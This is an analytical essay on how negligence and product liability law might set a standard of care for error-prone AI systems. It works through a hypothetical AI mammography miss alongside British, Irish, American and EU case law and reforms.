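# Setting a standard of care for AI systems that will always make some errors

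## Why an error is not by itself negligence

Negligence is the branch of civil law that makes people and firms pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The standard of care is the level of care the law requires in given circumstances, and conduct that falls below it is a breach. Courts developed these ideas for people such as doctors, drivers and engineers, and now have to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read medical scans, give advice and drive cars. Every such system gets some cases wrong, so a court or regulator needs a way to decide which errors someone must answer for.

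The running example is a hypothetical case with invented facts and figures. A hospital screens women without symptoms for breast cancer, using an AI system that scores each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for suspicion of cancer. Scans that score above a threshold go to a radiologist. The system clears the rest by itself, and those women get a letter saying their scans showed no sign of cancer. Fourteen months after getting this letter, one woman finds a lump. It is cancer, and it has spread to her lymph nodes. No radiologist looked at her scan, and nobody yet knows whether one would have seen anything on it. She sues the hospital, which is the system's deployer (the organisation that puts it to use), and the developer (the firm that built it).

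The system was wrong about her. Whether anyone was negligent is a separate question.

### What she has to prove

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The woman should have little trouble proving duty and damage, at least against the hospital, because it owes care to the people it screens and the spread of a cancer is bodily injury. Causation depends on medical evidence about how far the disease would have progressed had someone acted on the first scan. Breach is the hard element, and a wrong all-clear does not by itself establish it. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, discuss a similar mammography case and quote the usual American definition of negligence,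 conduct below a legal standard that protects others against "unreasonable risk of harm". A person who takes a reasonable risk with proper care is not liable if harm results.

The barrister Robert Kellar calls human fallibility an unspoken assumption of negligence law. Nobody expects perfect judgement from a doctor. He asks whether machines should get the same allowance, since they do not tire and they detect patterns that people cannot. The question is fair, but it matters more for some excuses than for others. A hospital can hardly blame fatigue for an error its software made, but it can still argue that the scan was ambiguous.

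A fully strict liability rule would avoid the problem, because the claimant would prove only the harm and its cause, and the defendant would pay however careful it was. (Product liability often stops short of this, because the claimant must also prove a defect.) Kellar sees a case for imposing strict liability on healthcare providers that use AI. A patient can rarely find out how an opaque system went wrong or who was responsible, and institutions can insure against the loss. The difficulty of proof is real, but a strict rule for machines alone would make the hospital pay for a miss that would cost it nothing if a careful radiologist had made it, even where the machine misses fewer cancers than the radiologist. As long as fault remains the rule, courts need a test for it, and they have developed that test furthest in claims against doctors.

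### The British and Irish tests

In *Hunter v Hanley*, a Scottish case of 1955, a patient sued after a hypodermic needle broke while a doctor was using it. Lord President Clyde, Scotland's senior judge, said that diagnosis and treatment leave ample room for genuine differences of opinion. To win, a patient must prove "such failure as no doctor of ordinary skill would be guilty of" when acting with ordinary care. This test sets a minimum standard. About half of all competent doctors are worse than the average competent doctor, and that alone does not make them negligent.

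English law takes its version of this principle from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). As Harder (2022) recounts in *The Professional Standard of Care*, a doctor gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain and makes the muscles convulse. He used no relaxant drug and held only the patient's chin and shoulders, and the convulsions fractured the patient's hip sockets. The expert witnesses used various techniques, but all agreed that a firm body of medical opinion opposed relaxant drugs. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor who follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body" of doctors is not negligent merely because others disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

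Later courts added that a responsible body must have accepted the practice when the doctor acted, whatever the profession thinks by the time of the trial. Harder also notes that the *Bolam* principle does not cover novel situations or mistakes that even an unskilled person taking care would have avoided. Both could arise with AI. When a hospital first lets software clear scans alone, there may be no settled practice for a responsible body to have accepted. An AI system could also attach one woman's result to another woman's file, a mistake that involves no question of professional opinion.

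*Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984) protected doctors further. Two doctors thought that their patient probably had tuberculosis but might have Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They ordered an invasive biopsy without waiting for a sputum test. The biopsy damaged a nerve to her vocal cords, and she turned out to have tuberculosis. Distinguished experts approved of the doctors' decision, but the trial judge preferred the opinion of another expert, who condemned it. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that preferring one body of expert opinion to another is no basis for a finding of negligence.

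English judges kept a power to intervene, although the rule, taken this far, seems to let a profession set its own legal standard. In *Hucks v Cole*, the Court of Appeal held a general practitioner liable for withholding penicillin from a patient with a potentially lethal infection, even though experts testified that other responsible doctors would have done the same.

The House of Lords stated that power in general terms in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A registrar failed to attend a small boy with breathing difficulties, and he suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. According to the headnote in Medical Law Reports' *Bolitho v City & Hackney HA* (1998), the defence admitted that failing to attend was negligent. The parties disputed whether the registrar would have put a tube into the boy's windpipe if she had come, and whether a competent doctor could have decided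 against it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a court need not accept expert opinion that lacks a logical basis. Where a practice involves weighing risks against benefits, the experts must have "directed their minds to the question of comparative risks and benefits" and reached a defensible conclusion. The Court of Appeal quoted those words in *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), a case about misread cervical smears.

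The defence experts in *Bolitho* passed this test, as Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* explains, so the boy's side lost despite the admitted breach. Judges seldom reject a body of medical opinion as illogical. According to Gatehouse Law's *Invitation to Treat*, the UK Supreme Court now calls the rule from *Hunter* and *Bolam* the "professional practice test" and applied it unanimously in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* in 2023.

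Ireland's version comes from *Dunne v National Maternity Hospital* (1989), and Hayes Solicitors' *'Dunne' principles remain the appropriate legal test for medical negligence in Ireland* sets it out. It starts from the *Hunter* formula and adds a rule for each side:

- A doctor who departs from general and approved practice is negligent only if no comparable doctor taking ordinary care would have done the same.
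- A doctor who follows general practice is still liable if the practice has "inherent defects which ought to be obvious" to anyone who thinks about it.

As in *Maynard*, judges do not choose between two honest medical opinions. Ireland's Supreme Court reaffirmed these principles in *Morrissey*, another case about cervical screening. Under the *Dunne* rule on departures, a hospital that replaces a radiologist with software is not negligent merely because other hospitals still use radiologists. The test is whether any careful hospital would have made the change.

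### Custom in American law

American courts do not let most trades set their own standard of care. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugs that had no working radio receivers, missed the storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because an entire trade can be too slow to take up "new and available devices". A trade's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find it careless.

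Doctors were the exception for most of the twentieth century. Under the professional custom test, a doctor who followed customary practice had met the standard. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) gives the two usual justifications, that lay jurors cannot judge medical methods and that doctors, unlike merchants, will put their patients' interests ahead of profit. In a 1985 case against Volkswagen, the Arizona Supreme Court used the profit argument to explain why doctors may set their own standard and automotive engineers may not. The developer of a mammography system looks more like Volkswagen than like a doctor, so the same argument would count against letting it set its own standard.

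*A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) describes *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case in which the Washington State Supreme Court found an ophthalmologist negligent even though he had followed the usual practice of his specialty. He did not test a 32-year-old woman for glaucoma, and she went blind. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Few courts have followed the decision.

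Peters's case against custom does not depend on *Helling*. He argues that custom is hard to prove, because experts often don't know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. Custom also protects obsolete methods and exposes doctors who adopt better ones early to liability. A review in 2000 found that about 40% of states had moved to asking what a reasonable physician would have done. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, find a reasonable-provider standard in the model jury instructions of every American jurisdiction. That count seems too high, because it includes New Jersey, where the model instruction, as quoted by Healthcare Perspectives Blog, refers to the skill "normally possessed and used by the average physician", a standard much closer to custom.

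### The new American restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes "restatements", which are organised summaries of case law that courts often follow but don't have to. Its members approved one on medical malpractice law in May 2024, according to the institute's announcement, *Torts: Medical Malpractice Is Approved* (2024).

Under section 5 of the approved draft, a provider must show a level of care, skill and knowledge that would be "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" who faced comparable circumstances. The ALI Adviser reports that Justice Jackson quoted this wording in a US Supreme Court dissent on 31 March 2026. The institute now lists the finished volume, *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Medical Malpractice*, for sale. Its editors could make stylistic and other agreed changes after the vote, so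 a lawyer citing the section should quote the volume.

The definition still leaves the judgement to the profession, but the test is what doctors consider competent rather than what they do. A commentary to the section says that it should be no defence that many other providers give similarly deficient care. It also calls *Helling* anomalous, so the institute did not mean to invite juries to overrule a whole specialty freely. The relevant circumstances include the patient's condition, the state of medical knowledge at the time, the resources available to the provider, and what the provider told patients or the public about its own skill. If the hospital's leaflet promised that its software was as good as two radiologists, the jury in the woman's case could take that promise into account.

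Section 6 generally requires a qualified expert to establish breach, with exceptions for matters of common knowledge and a few other situations. A provider can cite its compliance with an authoritative practice guideline as evidence of proper care, but a patient cannot establish breach merely by showing that the provider departed from one. Stewart and Peck object that this helps defendants without giving patients an equivalent way to prove breach, and that guidelines are often inconsistent or tainted by conflicts of interest. Suppose a radiology society issued a guideline on letting AI clear scans. If the hospital followed it, the hospital could cite that as evidence of proper care, but if the hospital ignored it, the woman would still need an expert to explain why that was careless.

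States do not have to adopt the new standard. The abstract of a *JAMA* analysis, reprinted in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), predicts that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

All these tests depend on some idea of which mistakes a careful practitioner would still make. For a system that scores scans and applies a threshold, part of the answer can be calculated.

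A false negative is a missed condition, like the woman's cancer. A false positive is an alarm for a condition that is absent. Suppose the hospital screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. The table gives invented results for the same system at three thresholds. Scans that score above the threshold go to a radiologist, so a lower threshold means more scans to review.

| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Cancers cleared (false negatives) | Healthy women flagged (false positives) | Healthy women cleared |
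|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 48 | 12 | 252 | 9,688 |
| Middle | 54 | 6 | 496 | 9,444 |
| Low | 57 | 3 | 993 | 8,947 |

The hospital used the middle setting, at which the system issued 9,450 all-clears. Six were wrong, including the woman's, so the false omission rate (the share of all-clear results that are wrong) was about 0.06%, or one in 1,575. The system also flagged 550 women, of whom 496 were healthy, so the false discovery rate (the share of flagged results that are wrong) was about 90%. Both rates describe the same system on the same day, and a lawyer can make it look superb or useless by quoting only one of them.

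The threshold trades missed cancers for false alarms because the scores overlap. Some cancers are faint and score low, and some harmless cysts and scars score high, so wherever the hospital sets the threshold, some cancers fall below it and some healthy women above it. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 6 more cancers but adds 244 false alarms, about 41 per extra cancer. Moving from the middle to the low one finds 3 more cancers but adds 497 false alarms, about 166 per extra cancer. Each false alarm takes a radiologist's time and may mean more imaging, a biopsy and weeks of worry for a healthy woman. The hospital could eliminate missed cancers by flagging everybody, but then the system wouldn't help it decide who needs a closer look.

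So the woman's lawyer can probably say truthfully that a lower threshold would have caught her cancer. But that is true of almost any missed case that had a score, and it shows that the hospital accepted a risk, as every screening programme does. A better question, drawn from *Bolitho*, is whether the people who chose the threshold compared the missed cancers with the false alarms and can defend the balance they struck. If nobody at the hospital or the developer looked at numbers like those in the table, the defence is weak, even if the threshold is a common one.

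*Helling* was also a dispute about a threshold. The specialty routinely tested patients for glaucoma only from age 40, and the court required the test for younger patients too. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one with glaucoma, and some healthy patients would also test positive. The best argument for the court's decision is that the eye-pressure test was simple and harmless. The same reasoning would be much harder to defend if the test led many healthy people to surgery.

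### Why some error remains

A better system can reduce both kinds of error at once, because its scores for cancers and healthy tissue overlap less, but it usually cannot reduce both to zero.

Suppose 100 women have scans that look identical in every respect the system can measure, and three of the women have cancer. The system will miss three cancers if it clears all 100 scans, or raise 97 false alarms if it flags them all. If it flags half of them at random, it will on average find one and a half cancers and raise 48.5 false alarms. More computing power does not help, since nothing in the images distinguishes the three women from the other 97. Some error is therefore irreducible for any system that has to either clear or flag each scan.

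The arithmetic also does not determine which answer to give. Clearing everyone produces the fewest errors, three, but a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance of cancer, *M* the harm of a miss and *A* the harm of a false alarm. Clearing a scan has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*, so flagging is better when *M*/*A* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which here is 97/3, or about 32. A doctor who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should flag all 100 women, and a doctor who thinks it is 20 times as bad should clear them. Both could be responsible doctors in the *Bolam* sense, although each would give some women the wrong answer.

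This kind of error is irreducible only given the information the system receives. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray that an ultrasound would show, and a shadow that looks harmless on one scan may be alarming when compared with a clean scan from two years earlier. In *Penney*, the Court of Appeal recorded the same limit for cervical smears, noting that an abnormality can lie too high for the usual instrument to reach and that even the best laboratories produce some false positives and false negatives. "No system could have told from this image" is therefore an incomplete defence in the mammogram case. If the hospital had the woman's earlier scans on file, her lawyer can ask why it never connected them to the system.

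Conditions also change after release. A developer tests a system on scans from certain machines and certain patients. If the hospital later buys new scanners or starts inviting younger women, the system's scores may separate cancers from healthy tissue less well. Monitoring can detect this, but slowly. Suppose the hospital screens 1,000 women a month at the middle threshold, and a change doubles the rate of missed cancers. The expected number of misses rises from 0.6 a month to 1.2, and most of them are discovered only when a woman returns with symptoms. Even a careful hospital could need many months to distinguish that increase from bad luck. But the hospital knows when it has installed new scanners, and if it never retested the system on their images, a woman whose cancer was missed has a stronger complaint than the wrong result alone.

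## Deciding whose conduct is judged, and by which rule

An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a duty, hold money or appear as a defendant. A negligence claim therefore has to be about the care that some person or firm took. For example, a court can judge a hospital's choice never to retest its software after buying new scanners.

She also cannot treat the software as a careless member of the hospital's staff. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees, meaning it pays for their negligence even when it was not at fault itself. But the employee must first have committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body backed by the Ministry of Justice, takes this position in its Legal Statement on liability for AI harms under English private law, published in final form in July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but judges will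 probably consult it because very few cases on AI harm have reached them, as Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI*.

### What each party could have done

In the mammogram case, the developer and the hospital made different decisions, and each had alternatives.

- The developer chose the scans that it trained and tested the system on, and it wrote the instructions. It could have collected more images of dense breasts, designed the system to compare a scan with earlier ones, or told hospitals which cancers the system tends to miss.
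- The hospital chose the product and the threshold, and it decided that no radiologist would look at scans below that threshold. It could have tried the system on its own past scans first, kept a radiologist on the scans of high-risk women, or told women that software alone had read their mammograms.

No radiologist saw the scan, so the third possible defendant, the professional user, is absent here. A radiologist who advised the hospital to let the system clear scans alone could still be a defendant, but the court would judge that advice, not the reading of one image. If a radiologist had looked at the scan and agreed with the software, the usual *Bolam* test would apply to that reading.

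A claim against the radiologist could then fail even though the system was wrong. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a clinician who reasonably relied on a tool has not breached any duty, so the patient has to look for another defendant. For hospital patients in England, the hospital is usually the best candidate.

### Duties a hospital cannot hand over

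A hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which means it may give the work to somebody else but stays responsible for how carefully the work is done. The leading English case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a schoolgirl who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson that outside contractors ran for the council. The UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable for any negligence by the contractors, even if it had chosen them carefully.

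The final version of the taskforce's statement covers duties of this kind, which the draft did not. Its example is an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust took on. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says the holder of such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* likewise says the trust could be liable for "a fault in the tool" even after taking every reasonable step to keep patients safe.

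The effect of the hospital's duty depends on what counts as a fault. If every wrong output counts, the hospital is in effect insuring its patients against error, and the woman wins once she proves that the error harmed her. *Woodland* does not support that rule, because one of its conditions is that the contractor was negligent. But if the woman has to prove that the developer was negligent, the duty does little more than give her a more convenient defendant.

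Locke, a solicitor, takes a position between these two in *New world order*. In one of his hypothetical cases, which is close to this one, an NHS trust sends a mammogram to an outside supplier, whose AI system marks it as normal although it shows signs of cancer. He argues that the trust owes the patient a reading that meets the standard of a responsible body of radiologists, "no matter to whom, or to what" it delegates the work. The court would ignore the method and ask whether a competent radiologist could have reached the same result.

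Locke's answer is the most attractive of the three. Before the hospital bought the software, the woman was entitled to a competent reading but not guaranteed a correct one, and there seems little reason why the purchase should entitle her to more or less than that. But the answer stretches *Woodland*, since it allows a breach to be found where possibly no human was careless, and no English court has yet adopted it. It also makes her claim depend on what a radiologist would have seen on the scan.

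A hospital that pays compensation can try to recover some of the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the developer is itself liable for the same damage. Otherwise the hospital depends on its purchase contract, which is why Clyde & Co call strong indemnities in such contracts crucial.

### Reasonable care and the evidence for it

The woman might prefer to sue the developer, particularly outside England; American states, for example, differ on whether hospitals owe non-delegable duties. She must then show that the developer owed her a duty, although she never dealt with it. The taskforce thinks the developer of a scan-reading application may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that errors in the output were likely to exist, would be hard for radiologists to detect, and would cause harm. The taskforce had in mind a tool that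 assists a radiologist. The argument for a duty is stronger if the system clears scans alone and the developer sold it for that purpose, because nobody will be there to detect the errors.

Foundation model developers, which train general-purpose models for others to build on, are in a different position because their models have so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen the one at issue. A&O Shearman point out that this leaves application developers in a "squeezed middle", facing claims from the people their products harm but unable to pass the cost up to the model's maker. The taskforce also suggests that a developer who sends out updates to deal with known risks may be assuming a duty by doing so. Although this seems to punish careful firms, A&O Shearman reply that withholding an update is riskier still, since it makes injuries more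 likely and could itself be a breach if a court finds a duty on other grounds.

Once a defendant owes a duty, the ordinary rule is reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable firm in its position would have taken. The rule suits both developers and hospitals, and it lets a court find a whole industry's practice inadequate, as Judge Hand did with tug operators in *The T.J. Hooper*. Its weakness is that someone has to find out what the firm did and explain what it should have done instead. For software that learned from data, Mandagere reports that the taskforce expects courts to focus on the training data and the tests of the software's output. The taskforce adds that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it genuinely difficult to predict how the software would fail.

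Developers will want to read that last point broadly, and courts should be careful with it. The developer in the mammogram case could not have predicted that its system would miss this particular woman's cancer, but it could easily have predicted that the system would miss about one cancer in ten, the invented rate at the hospital's threshold (6 of 60). A developer who knows that rate cannot call the harm unforeseeable. The defence makes sense only where competent testing would not have revealed the reason for the failure, such as an interaction with a scanner that did not yet exist.

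The hospital has a problem of its own with the Legal Statement. Among the taskforce's general observations, as A&O Shearman summarise them, is that a professional who fails to exercise oversight of an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent. The woman's lawyer would quote this, because the hospital removed the radiologist on purpose. The hospital could answer that oversight need not mean a second look at every scan, and that rechecking a sample of the all-clears is oversight too. The taskforce itself describes reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", which leaves room for that answer. (It also says that a professional may sometimes be negligent for not using AI.)

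### Two American claims that failed

Two American decisions show how a claim can fail for lack of evidence about what the defendant should have done. The first is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided on 19 May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was made up. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

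Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew that ChatGPT would make things up. The court rejected this argument. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge as writing that "such a rule would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence". A developer would be liable for every mistake its large language model made, however hard it had worked to prevent them. The court wanted evidence of the procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and of OpenAI's failure to use them, but Walters offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut this.

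The reasoning on negligence is sound and would apply to the mammogram system. Everyone who runs a screening programme knows that it will miss some cancers. If knowing this were enough to make a hospital negligent, the hospital would also have been negligent when radiologists read all the scans. The woman has to identify a precaution that the hospital or developer should have taken.

The decision is a weak precedent, though. It comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it, and the claim also failed for two other reasons. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and the court held that the output was not defamatory, partly because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about mistakes and Riehl did not believe what he read. Warnings to the reader matter in defamation because the harm comes through what the reader believes. In the mammogram case, a warning to the hospital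 would not have protected the woman, who received a letter saying that her scan showed no sign of cancer and had no reason to doubt it.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, also objects on his blog that if courts measure OpenAI against industry practice, it will nearly always pass, because as the largest firm it more or less sets that practice. Small developers without its resources might fail that test.

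The second case, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (opinion on Justia), concerns heart-screening software in Alabama. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic for heart tests in August 2015, after his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran up to 31 tests under a programme licensed from HeartWise. The clinic sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff typed them into software that compared them with preset rules and labelled each result normal or abnormal. Because the rules were fixed, the case is only an analogy for systems that learn from data. The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. According to one of the clinic's doctors, nobody interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died that October. A private autopsy found an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

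His widow sued, and in May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld judgment for HeartWise on her negligence claim. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the result to the licence, which left medical decisions to the doctors, but that was only one of several reasons. The court accepted that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules. But the widow had alleged bad interpretation and diagnosis, which were the doctors' job, rather than errors in the data entry or the rules. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint did not say so and none of her experts had testified to it. Her own cardiologist said that the programme was built for people in their fifties and that he blamed the clinic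 for using it on a man of 29.

HeartWise also remained a defendant. The court revived a fraud claim against it because there was evidence that Sampson had relied on HeartWise's public statements about its tests. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, on the procedural ground that nobody had properly put those claims before the lower court.

So a contract that leaves the medical judgement to doctors does not give a developer general immunity. It would help the mammogram developer even less, because the hospital used the system to clear scans without a doctor's judgement. If the developer sold it for that use, it can't say interpretation was somebody else's job. The woman's lawyer should allege negligent design and testing from the beginning, and find an expert who will say what was wrong with them.

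### A professional test for developers

Doctors are held to a standard based on their profession's own judgement. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether AI model developers should be treated the same way. Under this professional custom test, a jury could not find the developers' customs unreasonable.

Choi first clears away the idea that professions earn this test by being learned, licensed or trusted. Medicine in the nineteenth century had little prestige and a good deal of infighting, and courts applied the test to it anyway. He thinks that the explanation lies in the work, and he gives three conditions:

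1. Practitioners have to use a lot of judgement, because the science of the field is uncertain.
2. Bad outcomes are unavoidable for the same reason, even when the work is competent.
3. Society needs the service despite those outcomes.

When all three hold, jurors will be too ready to blame a practitioner for a loss that was a statistical certainty, and an essential service may suffer. Judging by custom imposes some discipline, because a practitioner who falls below what colleagues accept is still at fault.

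In earlier work Choi argued that ordinary software developers meet these conditions, but he doubts that AI modellers do. Programmers write conventional software line by line, and it can be too complex even for experts to master. A modeller mostly chooses a network structure, a learning algorithm and some settings, prepares the data, and lets the training process do the rest. Many of those choices are copied from what worked before. A model's error rates are also easier to measure than those of conventional software, although the measurements have limits. These differences make experts more likely to agree on baseline standards, and where they do, there is no need to defer to custom. Choi accepts that some of the work is still trial and error, and that competent modelling will produce harmful outcomes.

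His third condition weakens the developers' case most, because in 2024 Choi did not think that AI services were essential. He compares them with aviation in 1938, when the American Law Institute's first restatement of tort law classed flying as "ultrahazardous". Pilots could not control aircraft reliably, a crash did serious harm, and flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel. He would therefore hold AI developers strictly liable for now. Once AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would apply the professional test to work that still depends on disputed judgement and the reasonable care test to work on which experts agree.

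Rebecca Crootof observes in her Jotwell review that much here depends on the words "essential" and "substantial". She worries that judges could settle on a standard early and find it hard to change, and she suggests that different development choices could have different standards. She uses OpenAI to illustrate what is at stake. Under reasonable care, a jury could find that the company should not have released a product so widely given the harms it had identified. If the test were professional custom, OpenAI could reply that it does more to prevent harm than most of its competitors, and that would end the inquiry.

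The mammogram case supports Choi's doubts. Breast screening is essential, but radiologists provided it before the software existed and could do so again, so strict rules for the developer would not leave women unscreened. Perhaps only a few firms sell systems that clear scans without a radiologist, and a few competing companies hardly amount to a profession. It would also be odd to extend the professional custom test to software companies just as many American states stop applying it to doctors.

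The test would not favour developers in every respect, because professionals generally cannot disclaim liability for malpractice by contract, whereas software firms routinely limit theirs. That is a reason to restrict such contract terms, but a legislature could do so without letting developers set their own standard of care.

### Judging the output as a person's work

Reasonable care and the professional custom test both require a court to examine the developer's internal practices. To avoid this, Ryan Abbott, a law professor who also served in the expert group for the UK Legal Statement, proposes that tort law "treat AI like a person" and judge what the system did rather than how its developer designed it. He makes the proposal in his book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), in a passage that Choi quotes. The system's supplier would be liable if a person who did the same thing would have been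 negligent. The system itself would not become a legal person.

Abbott argues that suppliers of machines face a harsher rule than the workers those machines replace, because suppliers can be strictly liable for their products while workers are liable only for negligence. This could discourage firms from automating work that machines do more safely. He would hold suppliers liable only for negligence once they show that their system is safer than a reasonable person.

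This rule is attractive for the woman because she would need radiologists to look at her scan and say whether a competent colleague could have cleared it, rather than the training data or an expert in machine learning. Courts routinely hear this kind of evidence. Locke reaches nearly the same rule through the hospital's non-delegable duty, arguing that the system is doing a radiologist's job.

The problem is that software and radiologists make different mistakes. A system might miss fewer cancers than radiologists do but occasionally clear a scan with an obvious tumour because of a skin marker. Under Abbott's rule, the supplier is liable for each obvious tumour the system misses and gets no credit for the faint ones it catches that a radiologist would have missed. That result is defensible, since a careful radiologist is also liable for one lapse after thousands of good readings.

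The opposite case is harder to defend. Suppose the woman's tumour was too faint for any radiologist to see, but the developer knew of a fault in its software that hid such tumours and never sent out the free correction it had ready. The developer was plainly negligent, even though the software did no worse than a person would have. A court could use Abbott's comparison as one way to prove a breach, but it should not be the only way, because suppliers would then have no legal reason to make their systems better than the people they replace.

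### What "defective" means for a product that is known to err

Under strict product liability, the woman's claim would depend on whether the system was defective. The European Union rewrote its product liability law in the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, whether it runs on a hospital's machine or over the internet. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires.

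That test depends on what the public in general is entitled to expect, regardless of what this woman expected. The court must consider all the circumstances, including those the directive lists, such as the product's instructions and design, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release, safety regulations, and the needs of the people it is meant for. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with the directive's example of a smoke alarm, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A product is not defective merely because someone later releases a better one.

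None of this settles whether one missed cancer makes a screening system defective. Two English cases under the older European rules, which used a similar test, support different answers. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, and for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that it made no difference that the producers could not have avoided the infection. *Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned artificial hips with metal joints. All artificial hips wear, and some fail early. The judge held that this known tendency was not in itself a defect. The patients had to prove that their type of hip was less safe than the public was entitled to expect, and they did not.

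The woman's lawyer would use the blood case and the smoke alarm to argue that she was entitled to a correct answer about her own scan, and that the system failed at the one thing it was for. The developer would argue from the hip case, which is probably the better analogy. An infected bag of blood is different from a clean one, but the software that cleared her scan was the same software that flagged 54 other cancers, so nothing was wrong with her copy in particular. It makes more sense to ask how much error the public should have to accept from this kind of screening system, and whether this one exceeds that level.

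On that reading, a system could be defective because it misses far more cancers than its instructions indicate, or because its errors disproportionately affect one group. To take invented figures, it might miss one cancer in ten overall but one in three among women with dense breasts. A developer could not cure such a defect with a warning in the manual, because under the directive's preamble warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. European product law is stricter on this point than the Georgia court was in *Walters*. The developer would also struggle to use the defence that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, because it knew about the errors from its own tests.

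The directive therefore replaces the argument about how careful the developer was with one about acceptable performance. It also contains disclosure rules and presumptions that make a defect easier to prove. A woman screened in Dublin with a system sold in 2027 could use all of these provisions, but a woman screened in Liverpool with identical software probably could not. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, so it may cover a scanner with built-in AI but not software sold separately. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced in July 2025 that it would review this, and Clyde & Co expect a public consultation later in 2026. The gap is difficult to justify, since the harm to the patient does not depend on whether the software was built into the scanner or sold separately.

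### Who should pay in the United States

American law on defects is hard to apply to systems that err while working as designed. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. A mammogram system that clears a cancer has usually not departed from its design, so the woman would have to show that the design itself was defective. In many states, that means proving that a reasonable alternative was available. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, a paper listed on the project page for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the restatement for pushing aside an older test based on what consumers expect.

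The institute announced that project in 2024 and is still working on it. It is a set of principles rather than a restatement because, according to Mark Geistfeld, one of its two leaders, there are not yet enough decided cases to restate. It covers bodily injury and property damage but not defamation, so *Walters* would fall outside it. Other papers on the same page defend negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, and warn that strict liability would make compensation through insurance much more expensive. These papers do not represent the institute's views, but they show that Choi's preference for strict liability has serious opponents.

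On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, published a framework for dividing responsibility for clinical AI (Muoio 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong*). In November it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires the use of a particular product, the association would make that organisation responsible for the harmful errors that result.

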